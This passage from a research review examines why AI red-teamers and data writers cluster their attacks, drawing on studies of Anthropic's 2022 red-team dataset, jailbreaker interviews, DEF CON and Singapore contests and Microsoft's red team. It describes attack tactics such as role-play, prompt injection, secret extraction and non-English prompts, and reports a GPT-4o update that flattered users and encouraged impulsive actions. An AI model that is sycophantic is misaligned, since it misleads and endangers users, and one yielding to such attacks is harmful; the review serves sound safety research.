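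Neither remedy sends anyone to an area missing from the list, so both share the weakness of a fault tree with missing branches. Porter and Votta estimated that their scenarios addressed only about half of the faults the checklist covered. If a team found every fault in that half and the usual 35 percent of the rest, it would still find only about two-thirds of the total, even if its members rotated the scenarios. To reach areas missing from the list, the bank could leave one red-teamer without an assignment, or give everyone time to search freely before they see the list. They might still miss those areas, since people who choose for themselves may return to insults.

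### The missing test with red-teamers

No published experiment appears to have compared AI red-teamers or annotators who rotate between areas with those who stay in one. The case for rotating them rests on studies of creative tasks that lasted minutes and studies of breaks after which people returned to the same problem.

The bank could run a test during an ordinary project. After everyone has spent two days in one area, it could randomly choose half of the areas and swap the people working in them, while everyone else stays in the same area for the third day. It would then count the failure types found that day that were new for each area. Newcomers might find more of them because they have different habits, or because the change has refreshed their thinking. To separate these explanations, the bank could move some of the original red-teamers to another area for a day and then bring them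 back for a day. If they find as many new types as the newcomers do, time away is enough, and the bank doesn't need to train everyone in every area.

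## Experiments with annotators and paid data writers

Companies and universities recruit people online, often for a few cents per item, to write the questions and sentences that train and test language models. This work resembles red-teaming more than designing a bicycle rack does. The writers start from a page of instructions that usually includes examples, and in some projects they earn a bonus for making a model fail. They also produce thousands of items, so researchers can see patterns that wouldn't show up in a short sketching session.

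### Examples in the instructions

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions given to the writers of 14 English-language benchmarks, which are sets of questions for testing language models. For each benchmark, they identified the most common wording pattern in the instructions' examples and searched for it in the items the writers produced. On average, the pattern appeared in 73 percent of the examples and about 61 percent of the collected items.

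One of the benchmarks, QUOREF, tests whether a model can work out who or what a passage refers to. About 36 percent of the examples began with a phrase like "What is the name", and so did about 59 percent of the collected questions. Another, MC-TACO, tests common sense about time. All three of its examples about event duration used "how long", as did 88 percent of the duration questions people wrote, although they could have asked about duration in other ways.

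In five benchmarks, the pattern was more common in the writers' work than in the examples:

| Benchmark | Examples in instructions | Examples with the pattern | Training items with it | Test items with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARIQ | 18 | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| DuoRC | 10 | 70% | 85% | 84% |
| MultiRC | 7 | 14% | 38% | 42% |
| QUOREF | 11 | 36% | 57% | 60% |
| ROPES | 14 | 43% | 74% | 21% |

Parmar and colleagues point out that these benchmarks had relatively many examples, so adding more does not necessarily help. But copying is a poor explanation for the pattern in MultiRC, "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", because only one of the seven examples used it and people begin many questions that way anyway. In ROPES, the pattern became more common in the training items but less common in the test items.

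The overlap between examples and data can't show that the examples caused the repetition, because the creators of a benchmark probably choose examples of the questions they expect. Parmar and colleagues reply that benchmarks with similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching its own instructions. They also ran a small comparison, in which ten graduate students wrote five questions for each of two tasks, from instructions with or without examples:

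| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO questions with "how long" | 38% | 68% |
| QUOREF questions with "what is the name" | 8% | 32% |
| Different patterns, MC-TACO | 10 | 4 |
| Different patterns, QUOREF | 9 | 5 |

The examples increased use of their pattern by 30 percentage points in one task and 24 in the other. Design researchers found the same conformity with sketches. But more than a third of the duration questions used "how long" even without examples, so the examples can't account for all of the 88 percent in MC-TACO itself.

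Ten students are too few to give a precise estimate. The percentages are also consistent with 50 questions per condition, which is what the ten students would have written if each did both versions. If so, the order in which they did the versions could have affected the results, and Parmar and colleagues don't report that order.

### Repeated words and repeated subjects

Two questions can match the MC-TACO pattern but require different knowledge, such as "How long did the war last?" and "How long does an egg take to boil?" Rewording the first as "For how much time did the war continue?" avoids the pattern but asks the same thing.

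Some patterns reveal a narrow choice of subject. In DROP, a benchmark of numerical reasoning, 70 percent of the examples and 62.5 percent of the collected questions asked how many field goals, yards, points or touchdowns there were. When Parmar and colleagues trained a model only on DROP questions with this pattern, it scored 75.7 on test questions of the same kind and 31.8 on the others. A model trained on all the questions scored 76.0 and 78.9. The other questions evidently required something the model had not learned from the sports questions. Current models are far more capable, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest.

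Parmar and colleagues believe they underestimated the bias, because they counted only one pattern per benchmark and missed many paraphrases. But broad patterns such as "what is" inflate the figures, because they also match questions that people would have worded that way anyway. The bank would learn little from a similar search of its red-teamers' reports, because wording doesn't reliably indicate failure type.

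To reduce the bias, Parmar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each writer a different random sample. Writers might still copy what they saw, but they would no longer all copy the same examples. *LINGO* (Arunkumar, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes software that shows people who write instructions how repetitive their wording is. Its users produced more varied instructions, but the researchers tested the results on language models, so the effect on human writers is unknown.

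### Rewriting the same request

Chatbot developers pay people to write paraphrases because they need to know the different ways customers might phrase a request. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, changed one feature of this task at a time. They collected 200 paraphrases in each of 13 versions, allowed each worker to take part only once, and checked every paraphrase by hand. They also scored how far the wording departed from the original sentence, with higher scores for more new word sequences.

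| Version of the task | Paraphrases with the right meaning | Change in wording |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: two examples that changed both words and grammar | 74% | 68 |
| Two examples that changed only words | 90% | 55 |
| No examples | 84% | 63 |
| Bonus for a paraphrase nobody else wrote | 72% | 69 |
| No bonus | 78% | 66 |
| Prompts taken from other workers' paraphrases | 68% | 74 |

Workers who saw examples that changed little of the original wording wrote paraphrases that also changed little. Workers whose examples changed more of the wording made slightly more changes than those who saw no examples, though that difference could easily be chance. An organiser who has to show an example might therefore do better with one that changes a lot of the wording. But the versions of the task that produced the most varied wording also produced more paraphrases that changed the meaning, so someone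 would have to check the paraphrases.

Paying workers for novelty made almost no difference, even though the standard version paid them the same five cents for *matching* someone else. The novelty bonus could add little because 99 percent of correct paraphrases in the standard version were already distinct, so workers could earn it without trying. A bank that paid for every report with new wording would have the same problem.

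### Forbidding the obvious answer

A stricter method is to prohibit common answers. Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity*, trace this idea to the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004. Two players look at the same image and type single words to describe it. When both type the same word, it becomes a label for the image, and later players can't use it. Once "dog" is prohibited, the next pair might add new information by typing "leash" or "grass", or they might type "puppy", which would add very little.

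Larson and colleagues extended the method to sentences. After each round of paraphrasing, a simple program identified words typical of each kind of request. In the next round, software rejected any submission that contained those words. Workers paraphrasing "What is the capital of Florida?" without the word "capital" wrote sentences such as "where is the seat of government in florida".

The researchers tested forbidding certain words in five collections of requests to virtual assistants. With six forbidden words, vocabulary grew by 6 to 42 percent compared with no restrictions. BERT, a language model from 2018, also made more mistakes. With only two forbidden words, its accuracy at recognising what people wanted fell from 88 to 55 percent on a set of flight requests, though the median fall across the researchers' tests was 9 points. Some sentences became odd, such as a request for "new shoes"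 for a car instead of new tyres, and the researchers suggest two forbidden words may be enough.

Forbidding words could not widen the subject matter, because the researchers checked by hand that each paraphrase kept its original meaning. Every paraphrase of the Florida question, for example, is still a request for the capital. New wording can still expose failures in a system that understands a request only when it contains certain words. Today's models handle varied wording much better than BERT, although a bank might still find phrasings that its chatbot misunderstands.

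Whether such a ban would help red-teamers depends on what it covers. If the bank rejected reports containing the word "insult", it would receive reports of mockery instead. If it rejected the whole category, red-teamers would have to find another failure type to get paid. Software can enforce the first rule, but the second requires a person or a reliable model to decide which reports belong together. Without that check, red-teamers could obey the ban and still report the same type of failure, just as students told not to copy the bicycle's features could still draw another bicycle.

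Larson and colleagues also compared forbidden words with a method from *Outlier Detection for Improved Data Quality and Diversity in Dialog Systems* (2019), which takes the most unusual paraphrases from one round and uses them as prompts for the next. They trained BERT on each kind of data and tested it on the others. After training on ordinary paraphrases, it scored 99.3 percent on other ordinary paraphrases but only about 83 percent on data from either method. Training on a mixture of all three kinds gave at least 97.6 percent on each, without using more data in total. The two methods therefore seem to add different kinds of variety, so an organiser could reasonably use both.

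Language models can now do some of this work. *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023) already reported that ChatGPT's paraphrases were longer than people's and contained more unique words. An organiser who only needs new wording may get it more cheaply from a model, leaving people free to look for new failure types.

### Experts who point out what is missing

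An expert can also read the data as it comes in and tell writers which kinds of content are missing. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared this with ordinary data collection. Workers read a short text and wrote one statement that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Writers in such tasks often give the answer away, for example by using certain words mostly in the incorrect statements, so a model can learn to recognise these without reading the text.

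Each of the three groups had about thirty to forty workers, and the researchers matched the groups on a writing test. The control group worked for five weekly rounds without guidance. In the other two groups, linguists studied each round's data and banned words that gave away the answer. They also paid bonuses of 5 to 10 cents for optional challenges, such as referring to two points in time or relying on background knowledge. One of these groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

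Guidance reduced the weaknesses the linguists had targeted. Statements revealed their own answers less often than in the control group, and models scored about 5 points lower on the guided data, which suggests this data was harder. But models trained on it did no better on material from other sources, and Parrish and colleagues found no benefit beyond the targeted weaknesses. The chatroom had no measurable effect on the data, although it nearly doubled the time the linguists spent.

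The challenges, unlike Larson and colleagues' forbidden words, could change what a statement was about. Because workers received both the challenges and the banned words, the experiment can't separate their effects. Workers attempted the challenges in only 29 percent of examples in the group without the chatroom and 21 percent in the group with it. They tended to avoid abstract challenges such as background knowledge, and more than half said in a survey that they would have done more for higher pay.

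These results support giving red-teamers a specific list of neglected failure types, as long as the bank expects improvement only in the areas on the list. A vague request to "be creative" might be easier to ignore than a paid request for an unapproved loan. Including the linguists' time, each example written with guidance cost 31 percent more than in the control group, or 59 percent more with the chatroom.

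An organiser can also choose different writers instead of giving the same ones new instructions. *More Diverse Dialogue Datasets via Diversity-Informed Data Collection* (2020) describes a system that used running statistics on the collected conversations to decide which participants to collect more from. The resulting conversations were significantly more diverse than those from ordinary collection. The bank could similarly give more hours to people whose reports differ from everyone else's, though it would need to confirm that the reports differ in the types of failure they describe.

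### What people write when they try to fool a model

In most of these projects, writers were not working against a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested how writing changes when people try to make a model fail. They randomly assigned workers to three groups, and 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions about short Wikipedia passages. One group wrote ordinary questions, one tried to fool BERT, and one tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and people trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong.

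The researchers counted how questions began in three samples of 1,130 questions, all about the same passages:

| First word | Ordinary questions | Attempts to fool BERT | Questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |
| Anything else | 346 | 353 | 334 |

Trying to fool BERT narrowed the range of questions. If we treat each row as a type, the effective number of types falls from 3.7 for ordinary questions to 3.4 for questions meant to fool BERT and 3.0 for those that succeeded. A question's first word is a crude guide to its content, but "who" and "when" questions usually ask for people and dates. People who tried to fool ELECTRA also asked about dates less often.

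The narrowing comes partly from what people wrote and partly from what the researchers kept. People asked fewer questions about dates when they had an opponent, and the ones they did ask succeeded less often than other questions. An organisation that stores only successful attacks will therefore have a record narrower than what its red-teamers tried, which could mislead anyone who uses it to judge whether the red-teamers were fixated.

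Kaushik and colleagues suggest that writers noticed which questions the model answered well and stopped asking them. That would be a sensible response to the bonus and need not involve fixation. It may also have led some writers to new content. In samples of 100 questions, 18 of those written to fool BERT required numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary questions. For ELECTRA, the figures were 9 and 10, so the shift may have depended on the model's weaknesses or been due to chance. People who faced a model also received feedback and a bonus, so the study can't show which of these changed their behaviour.

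Models trained on the adversarial questions did better on other questions written to fool models, but usually worse on a broad range of ordinary ones. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside test sets after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones. Models also tended to do better after training on a random selection of attempts than after training only on successful ones. These results suggest that a bank should not repair its chatbot using only its red-teamers' successful attempts. They concern training, so they don't show that adversarial writers are worse at finding failures.

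To counter the narrowing, Kaushik and colleagues propose giving writers existing questions to edit until the model gets them wrong. The organiser would control the range of starting points, for instance by choosing equal numbers of questions about fees, loans and privacy. But writers might stay close to the questions they receive, so failure types absent from the starting set could remain missing.

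### Paying more for confident mistakes

If a flat bonus encourages people to find easy failures, an organiser can pay more for valuable ones. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost describe a game in which people earned money by finding web pages that a program misclassified. One version of the program detected hate speech so that advertisers could avoid pages containing it.

The designers had to revise the game several times. At first, players waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, because other people had to check each page. When the designers added an instant response from the program, players mostly submitted harmless pages that the program had wrongly flagged. These were easier to find than the hateful pages the designers wanted, which the program had labeled harmless. Some players also submitted random pages and insisted that the program was wrong.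 The designers therefore split the game into two tasks, one for each type of error.

They also tied the bonus to the program's confidence, paying a player up to 50 cents for a page that it misclassified with complete confidence and less if its confidence was lower. Low-confidence errors are relatively easy to find by checking doubtful cases, but a confident error may go unnoticed until it causes harm.

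The researchers compared the game with a standard check, in which people inspected pages sampled across the range of confidence scores. In the hate-speech task, 27 percent of the pages from players exposed an error, compared with 9 percent in the standard check. For a program that detected adult content, the figures were just over 25 percent and 16 percent. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the program had classified the page as harmless with complete confidence.

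Players of the game clearly found errors that the standard check tended to miss. The results can't show how much the confidence bonus contributed, because no group played the final version for a flat bonus. Players also chose their own pages, while the people doing the standard check had to inspect whatever the sample contained.

The bonus rewarded severity more than novelty. A player who found one kind of hate speech that the program missed could keep submitting pages of that kind and earn the full amount. Attenberg and colleagues report that the errors formed coherent groups, which they take as evidence that the program had systematic blind spots. However, players who repeated a successful idea would also produce coherent groups. Rewarding breadth would require lowering the payment each time someone reported another failure of the same type.

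The game could also direct people to new areas to search. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a later method in which a computer summarises a model's confident predictions as simple rules, and workers receive one rule at a time to challenge. Giving each worker a different rule would divide the search much as parameterised instructions do, although the rules can cover only the model behaviour that the summary captures.

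### Labels suggested by a language model

People who label existing text can't choose which failures they see, but suggestions can still influence which ones they record. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled quotations from community conversations. The main set contained 200 quotations about the COVID-19 pandemic in New York, with 20 possible labels such as a reason for getting vaccinated or an unmet need. Five people labelled each quotation. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

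About 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 picked were also chosen by a majority of the people who saw no suggestions. With suggestions, the figure rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the labels appeared on screen. The share that all five people chose rose from 8 to 38 percent when the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers but did not finish faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about the quality of the suggestions.

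The suggestions made at least one rare label more common. Majorities applied "basing decisions on data" to only 4 quotations without suggestions, but to 19 when people saw suggestions as text. So a suggestion can broaden what annotators record. The experiment can't show whether the additional labels were correct, because reasonable people could disagree about many of the quotations.

The bank's annotators might all depend on the same suggestions and miss the same failures. Suppose a model reads the chatbot's conversations and suggests failures, but never suggests that answers in Polish are worse than those in English. Five annotators could all overlook the problem, and their agreement would wrongly reassure the bank. The model would also appear more accurate than it is when scored against their labels. In the experiment, GPT-4 scored 0.47 out of 1 against labels from people who had worked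 alone, but 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

The participants were not experts, and GPT-4 is much weaker than current models. Better suggestions would probably reduce annotation errors, but people who accept most suggestions would still miss whatever the model misses.

Annotators can instead work alone first and see a model's suggestions afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled what texts in several languages reveal about their speakers, used this order to avoid anchoring. An expert then reviewed the cases where people and models disagreed. In several, a model had flagged something that people had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. The project had no group that saw the suggestions first, so it can't measure how much anchoring the delay prevented. It does show that annotators can still benefit from a model's help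 after making their own judgments, much as the packaging designers benefited from seeing other people's ideas only after brainstorming.

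## What records of red-teaming and interviews show

Experiments with data writers show that examples and pay can change what people write. Records of red-teaming outside experiments rarely include a comparison group, but details such as what workers were paid for and what they never tried make some explanations for why their attacks cluster more likely than others.

### A few people wrote most of the attacks

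*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks on its early chatbots from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. The chatbots are obsolete, but the paper explains in detail how the company instructed and paid the workers.

After each message, a worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four rounds. At the end, the worker rated how successful the attack had been, and by these ratings about 35 percent of attacks succeeded.

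About 50 workers wrote roughly 80 percent of the attacks, an average of some 620 each, while the other workers averaged about 28. The formula for the effective number of types can also be applied to people. Even if each group had divided its attacks equally among its members, the dataset's authorship would be only as varied as if 116 equally active people had written it.

The dataset therefore depends heavily on the habits of a few prolific workers, and its breadth depends on how much their favourite types of attack overlapped. Anthropic could link each attack to an anonymous worker, so a researcher with those links could compare each prolific worker's first hundred attacks with their last hundred. If the later attacks covered fewer types, practice might have created a mental set, although the workers might also have repeated themselves because they were tired.

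### What the instructions and the pay encouraged

Reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations and gave each one up to two of 20 tags describing what the attack was about. The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying and harassment. Self-harm, terrorism and animal abuse were among the less common tags.

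The instructions could account for much of this pattern. They were to get the chatbot to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and they included a short list of example topics. Three of the five most common tags (discrimination, hate speech and bullying) closely fit that description. No group worked without the topic list, so its effect on what people wrote is unknown.

Other parts of the instructions encouraged variety by telling workers to be creative and avoid obvious profanity. Workers also had to describe their plan before each attack, and a set of five conversations typically covered five topics. The attacks might have clustered even more without these measures.

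Nearly all the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for each completed set of five conversations, so faster work earned more. Some workers reused a single request for an insult, changing only the target and the insult's first letter. With 20 targets and 26 letters, such a template yields 520 attacks, enough to fill 104 sets and earn at least $780, but all of them belong to one failure type. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this habit to the workers' incentive to complete as many tasks as possible in the time they had.

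The template's influence is visible in the dataset. A map in Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a short memo with the same title as the paper, places similar attacks close together. One labelled cluster is for offensive terms that start with a given letter. Eight of the map's 26 labels concern insults, profanity or discrimination, though the labels don't show how large each cluster is.

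The idea that people repeat whatever succeeds fits this dataset less well. By the workers' own ratings, requests for advice on violence tended to succeed more often than attempts to provoke offensive language. But at the published rate, workers earned the same for a completed conversation whether or not the attack succeeded, so they earned nothing extra by moving to an area where the chatbot was weaker. A bank that paid this way should expect many quick attacks.

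Some attacks were unpredictable. One small cluster concerned animal abuse, another contained subtle attempts to draw out misinformation, and 916 attacks, or 2.4 percent of the total, were attempts to get personal information. Reviewers also often used the tag "other", so workers had ideas that the 20 tags did not cover. A tally of tags would hide that variety, because two conversations tagged "other" may have nothing in common.

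### What nobody tried

Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that involved writing computer code, although the models were trained partly on code. The dataset also lacks role-play attacks, in which the red-teamer asks the chatbot to speak as a malevolent character. Anthropic's staff discovered that this kind of attack could succeed while they were informally testing a model trained on human feedback. Crowdworkers had made 7,871 attacks on models of that kind.

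Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for gaps in so large a dataset. One person's attacks tend to resemble each other, though, so the number of people is a better guide to chance than the number of attacks. Suppose a share *q* of all such workers would try a code attack under these instructions. The probability that none of 324 workers tries one is

(1 − q)^324

This falls below 5 percent once *q* exceeds about 0.9 percent. If only the 50 prolific workers made enough attempts to reach such an unusual idea, the limit rises to about 6 percent. Either way, very few such workers would have thought of attacking the models' ability to write code, or chosen to try it.

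The gap in code attacks has several plausible causes. Many workers may not have known how to program, or may not have realised that the chatbot could. The instructions also asked them to make the chatbot *say* bad things, which was unlikely to bring programming to mind. Ganguli and colleagues could have told workers that code attacks were possible, but kept the instructions less prescriptive to encourage creativity. They write that it is unclear how to strike the right balance.

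Lack of skill is a poor explanation for the missing role-play attacks, because asking a chatbot to play a character takes no technical knowledge. Fixation on direct requests could explain why nobody tried it, but so could the pay, since a worker who earns money by finishing quickly has little reason to experiment. The staff had other advantages, including knowledge of how the model worked, so their success doesn't show what held the crowdworkers back.

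Role-play soon became better known. In interviews a few months later, self-taught red-teamers described it as a tactic, and it was one of the most successful strategies at a public contest in August 2023.

### How tactics spread

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Some worked on professional red teams or in research, but most did it in their own time. They learned from screenshots on Twitter and Reddit and from private chat groups. One participant described a circle of perhaps a dozen active people who would "mess around with the same idea over and over", as performers do in improvised comedy.

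Professional teams also drew on the work of amateurs on Twitter. A member of one team said it had originally worked from an academic framework, but started again when it began testing systems that produce text, and built its tools the way Twitter users were building theirs. A company that hires professionals may therefore get many of the ideas that amateurs are already posting online.

Inie and colleagues catalogued 12 strategies and 35 more specific techniques for attacking a model, so sharing did not lead everyone to use the same method. But people could use all 35 techniques to provoke the same type of failure. The study does not report how often participants used each technique or which failures they found with it.

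The recruitment method may also make the community look more close-knit than it was. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each to suggest others, so someone working alone on unusual failures would probably never have been recommended. The interviews are good evidence that tactics spread through a network, but weaker evidence about how narrowly red-teamers search in general.

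Most participants attacked models out of curiosity or for fun, so payment by volume can't explain why they returned to the same ideas. Attention from others might explain it, because some mentioned getting credit for sharing a good example. Several doubted that offensive language, which drew much of the public attention, was the most harmful thing a model could produce.

Successful attacks often stopped working as developers fixed their models, which gave people a reason to try something new. However, Inie and colleagues found that specific techniques often became outdated sooner than the broader strategies behind them, so a red-teamer could change the details of an attack and keep the same strategy.

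The participants' habits suggest two ways to search more widely. One participant said that if you "give me an actual goal for it to do, I'm full of ideas", which fits the memory account of fixation. Another described a spreadsheet with groups of people along one side and methods of attack along the other, so that a tester could try every combination. The spreadsheet works like a set of parameterised instructions, but the interviews don't show whether using it uncovered more types of failure than an unplanned search.

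Most participants kept no organised record of what they had tried, though many thought they should keep one. Without a record, a red-teamer may not realise that half of their attempts that week were about insults.

### A board of set tasks

Contest organisers can spread a search by offering points for different kinds of failure. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models in an event with 21 set tasks. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the number of conversations for each task. These are some of them:

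| Task | Conversations | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | 13.5% |
| Make a mathematical error | 1,668 | 9.5% |
| Grant an employee administrator access | 1,378 | 7.9% |
| Give a harmful response without using listed techniques | 678 | 3.9% |
| Give a harmful response using a known technique | 643 | 3.7% |
| Behave worse in another language than in English | 414 | 2.4% |
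| Give false information about US citizens' rights | 275 | 1.6% |
| Treat majority and minority groups inconsistently | 191 | 1.1% |

The three most popular tasks took up 31 percent of the 17,469 conversations. The effective number of tasks was 18.0 out of 21, so the conversations were spread almost evenly. Participants averaged fewer than eight conversations each, so most of them can't have tried all 21 tasks, and the variety came from different people choosing different tasks.

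This is a good result for the task list, but the organisers had chosen the failure types in advance. The figures don't cover types missing from the list or measure repetition within a task. For example, they don't show how many different methods were used in the 2,350 conversations about credit cards.

Two of the least popular tasks took a lot of work. To show that a model treated groups inconsistently, a participant had to compare its answers about a majority and a minority. The language task required a similar comparison and knowledge of a second language. Extracting a secret took only one successful conversation, and the problem was familiar to people at a hacking conference. Effort, skill and familiarity could all have contributed to the imbalance. If teachers or nurses had faced the same tasks and also preferred the credit card task, hackers' habits would be a less likely explanation.

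Participants showed no general reluctance to try new methods. One task asked them to reproduce a known prompt injection, a message designed to override a chatbot's instructions, and another prohibited the techniques on the organisers' handout. Participants had almost the same number of conversations for each task. However, some may have made only small changes to a prohibited technique.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the main conclusions of the organisers' later report. The most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary chatbot use. They included asking for role-play or a story, and speaking as an authority on the topic. The conclusions don't include the number of participants who relied on each strategy.

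The conference changed its format the next year, moving away from the search for one-off prompts, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 participants wrote 200 "flaw reports" about unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and earned $7,400 in bounties. The format may discourage repetition, because a single report could cover fifty versions of one insult, but these totals do not show how many types of flaw participants found.

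### When the first attack works

In January 2026, Singapore invited more than 80 red-teamers from 14 countries to attack simulated applications, each containing a secret code. Participants gained nothing by finding the same code twice. The *Challenge Report* (2026) from IMDA, the government agency behind the event, describes seven tasks in English and the same seven in a regional language. Every task involved leaking protected information, so the event can't show how people spread their effort across harms.

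The Vietnamese participants quickly found a weakness in how the systems handled their language, and used it to finish the easy tasks within 30 minutes. They then tried Vietnamese prompts on systems set up for other languages, but had less success. Trying the same method first was sensible because it took little effort. Persisting after repeated failures would look more like fixation, but the report doesn't record how long they continued.

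People may also try fewer methods because they don't need more. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) compares an attack in English, which took more than an hour and 58 techniques to succeed, with one in Khmer, which succeeded with the first simple question. The English search looks far more varied if judged by the number of techniques, but the difference may lie entirely in the systems.

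The bank could make the same mistake when it compares reports from before and after an upgrade. If the new chatbot resists the usual attacks, red-teamers will have to try more methods, even if their habits have not changed. To compare two groups of red-teamers fairly, the bank should give them the same version of the chatbot.

Contests also show large differences in skill. In Singapore, only six people completed all 14 tasks. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a contest where about a third of the more than 200 players solved everything and many solved very little. Organisers can calculate each player's coverage, but players are told what to look for. Someone who can extract every secret on request may still overlook a failure that nobody has described.

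### Datasets made from earlier datasets

One team's narrow search can also limit later teams that reuse its attacks. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports interviews with 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets, which are collections of attacks for testing models. Ten of them reused existing datasets and often inherited the categories of harm. The paper compares four widely used datasets, including Anthropic's 2022 collection. Someone who tests a new model only with that collection will not test whether it can write harmful code.

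Large datasets can be repetitive. One participant in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had used a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions and said that most of its sentences restated the same action. Another found that many prompts in a different dataset differed only superficially. A researcher could mistake these restatements for a wide range of failures.

Software filters can narrow a collection further. One participant selected attacks with an automated moderation tool, then kept only those whose responses a second tool flagged as unsafe. This saves a lot of reading, but it removes any failure that the tools don't detect.

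The participants had reasons other than fixation to reuse datasets. Some had few alternatives when they began, and others wanted to compare their results fairly with published work, which requires the same test material. Several also understood the risk of repetition and said that a large search needs variety as well as coverage, but this awareness evidently did not prevent repetition.

People who create a new dataset still have to choose what belongs in it. One participant defined 22 categories before collecting attacks, while another read users' conversations first and then sorted them into six. According to the paper, a list written in advance may miss unexpected harms, while categories created afterwards depend more on the researcher's interpretation. In a third project, the team asked people about social stigmas and read research on them, then kept those that seemed reasonable to the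 team and to people living in the United States.

The participants' training may also have limited them. All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red-teaming. Nineteen studied only single exchanges with a model, so they could not find failures that develop over a conversation. The interviews included no similar group of psychologists or bankers, so they can't show how much of this came from professional habit. Convenience may also have played a part, since single exchanges are easier to produce and score.

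The sample was mostly academic, with 15 doctoral students and only three people from industry. It is therefore better evidence about public research datasets than about the private work of company red teams.

### Starting from the harm

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's AI red team from the inside. The team began in 2018 with a focus on conventional security flaws and attacks on older kinds of AI. As the company's products changed, it added harms such as bias and dangerous advice. By October 2024 it had tested more than 100 products.

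Its first lesson is to begin with the harm a product could cause and work backwards to how it might happen. At the bank, a red-teamer who starts with a favourite attack may ask what else it can make the chatbot say, while one who starts with a customer losing their home might think of bad mortgage advice, a missed payment warning or a misunderstood question in Polish. If people search memory by association, starting with the harm should lead to different ideas than starting with the attack.

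Some of Microsoft's tests required no attack. Testers played users in distress and checked how the chatbot responded. The team also asked an image generator for pictures of bosses and secretaries without specifying their gender, repeated each request 50 times, and recorded how the system portrayed them. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that most AI safety research assumes an attacker who means to cause harm, and so overlooks the ways systems fail by accident. A red-teamer who thinks only about defeating safeguards could easily overlook these failures too.

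The team also has a good reason to reuse familiar methods. Real attackers often rely on simple techniques, so Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend prioritizing them. A team can follow this advice and still search widely by using the same simple methods to look for many kinds of harm.

Software helps the team try more variations than people could by hand. People still decide which risks matter and define new categories of harm, because standard safety tests measure harms that someone has already described. If the bank automated only the known categories, it would find insults faster but would be no closer to finding the unapproved loans.

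This is the team's account of its own work, and it includes no count of the failure types found with different approaches. The range of harms may have grown because the team started from consequences, because it consulted more specialists, or because the products could fail in new ways. The advice is reasonable, but the account can't show how much difference the advice made.

### A failure that testers noticed

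Even when red-teamers notice an unfamiliar failure, their organisation may not act on it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that the company released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no dedicated test for sycophancy and went ahead.

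At least some people had sensed a problem, so a fixated search does not fully explain what happened. They may not have identified the problem as sycophancy, or the company may have given a vague concern less weight than its formal results. The second possibility resembles the fault-tree experiments, in which people underestimated causes that the diagram did not name. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports OpenAI's conclusion that companies should test for behavioural problems in a model as they would for any other safety risk.

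A dedicated test would help with sycophancy but not with the next unnamed failure. To catch such failures, the bank could let testers file reports that fit no category and require someone to investigate them before launch. The investigator could ask for the conversations that caused concern and try to reproduce the pattern.

A single case proves that a serious failure can reach the public after testers have sensed it, but it can't show how often this happens, because outsiders mostly hear about a tester's unease when the product later fails. If testers feel uneasy before most launches, and most of those launches go well, their unease is a poor warning. To find out how well unease predicts failure, a company would have to record every such concern before launch and check later which ones had identified a real problem.

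## Red-teaming exercises that changed the instructions or the people

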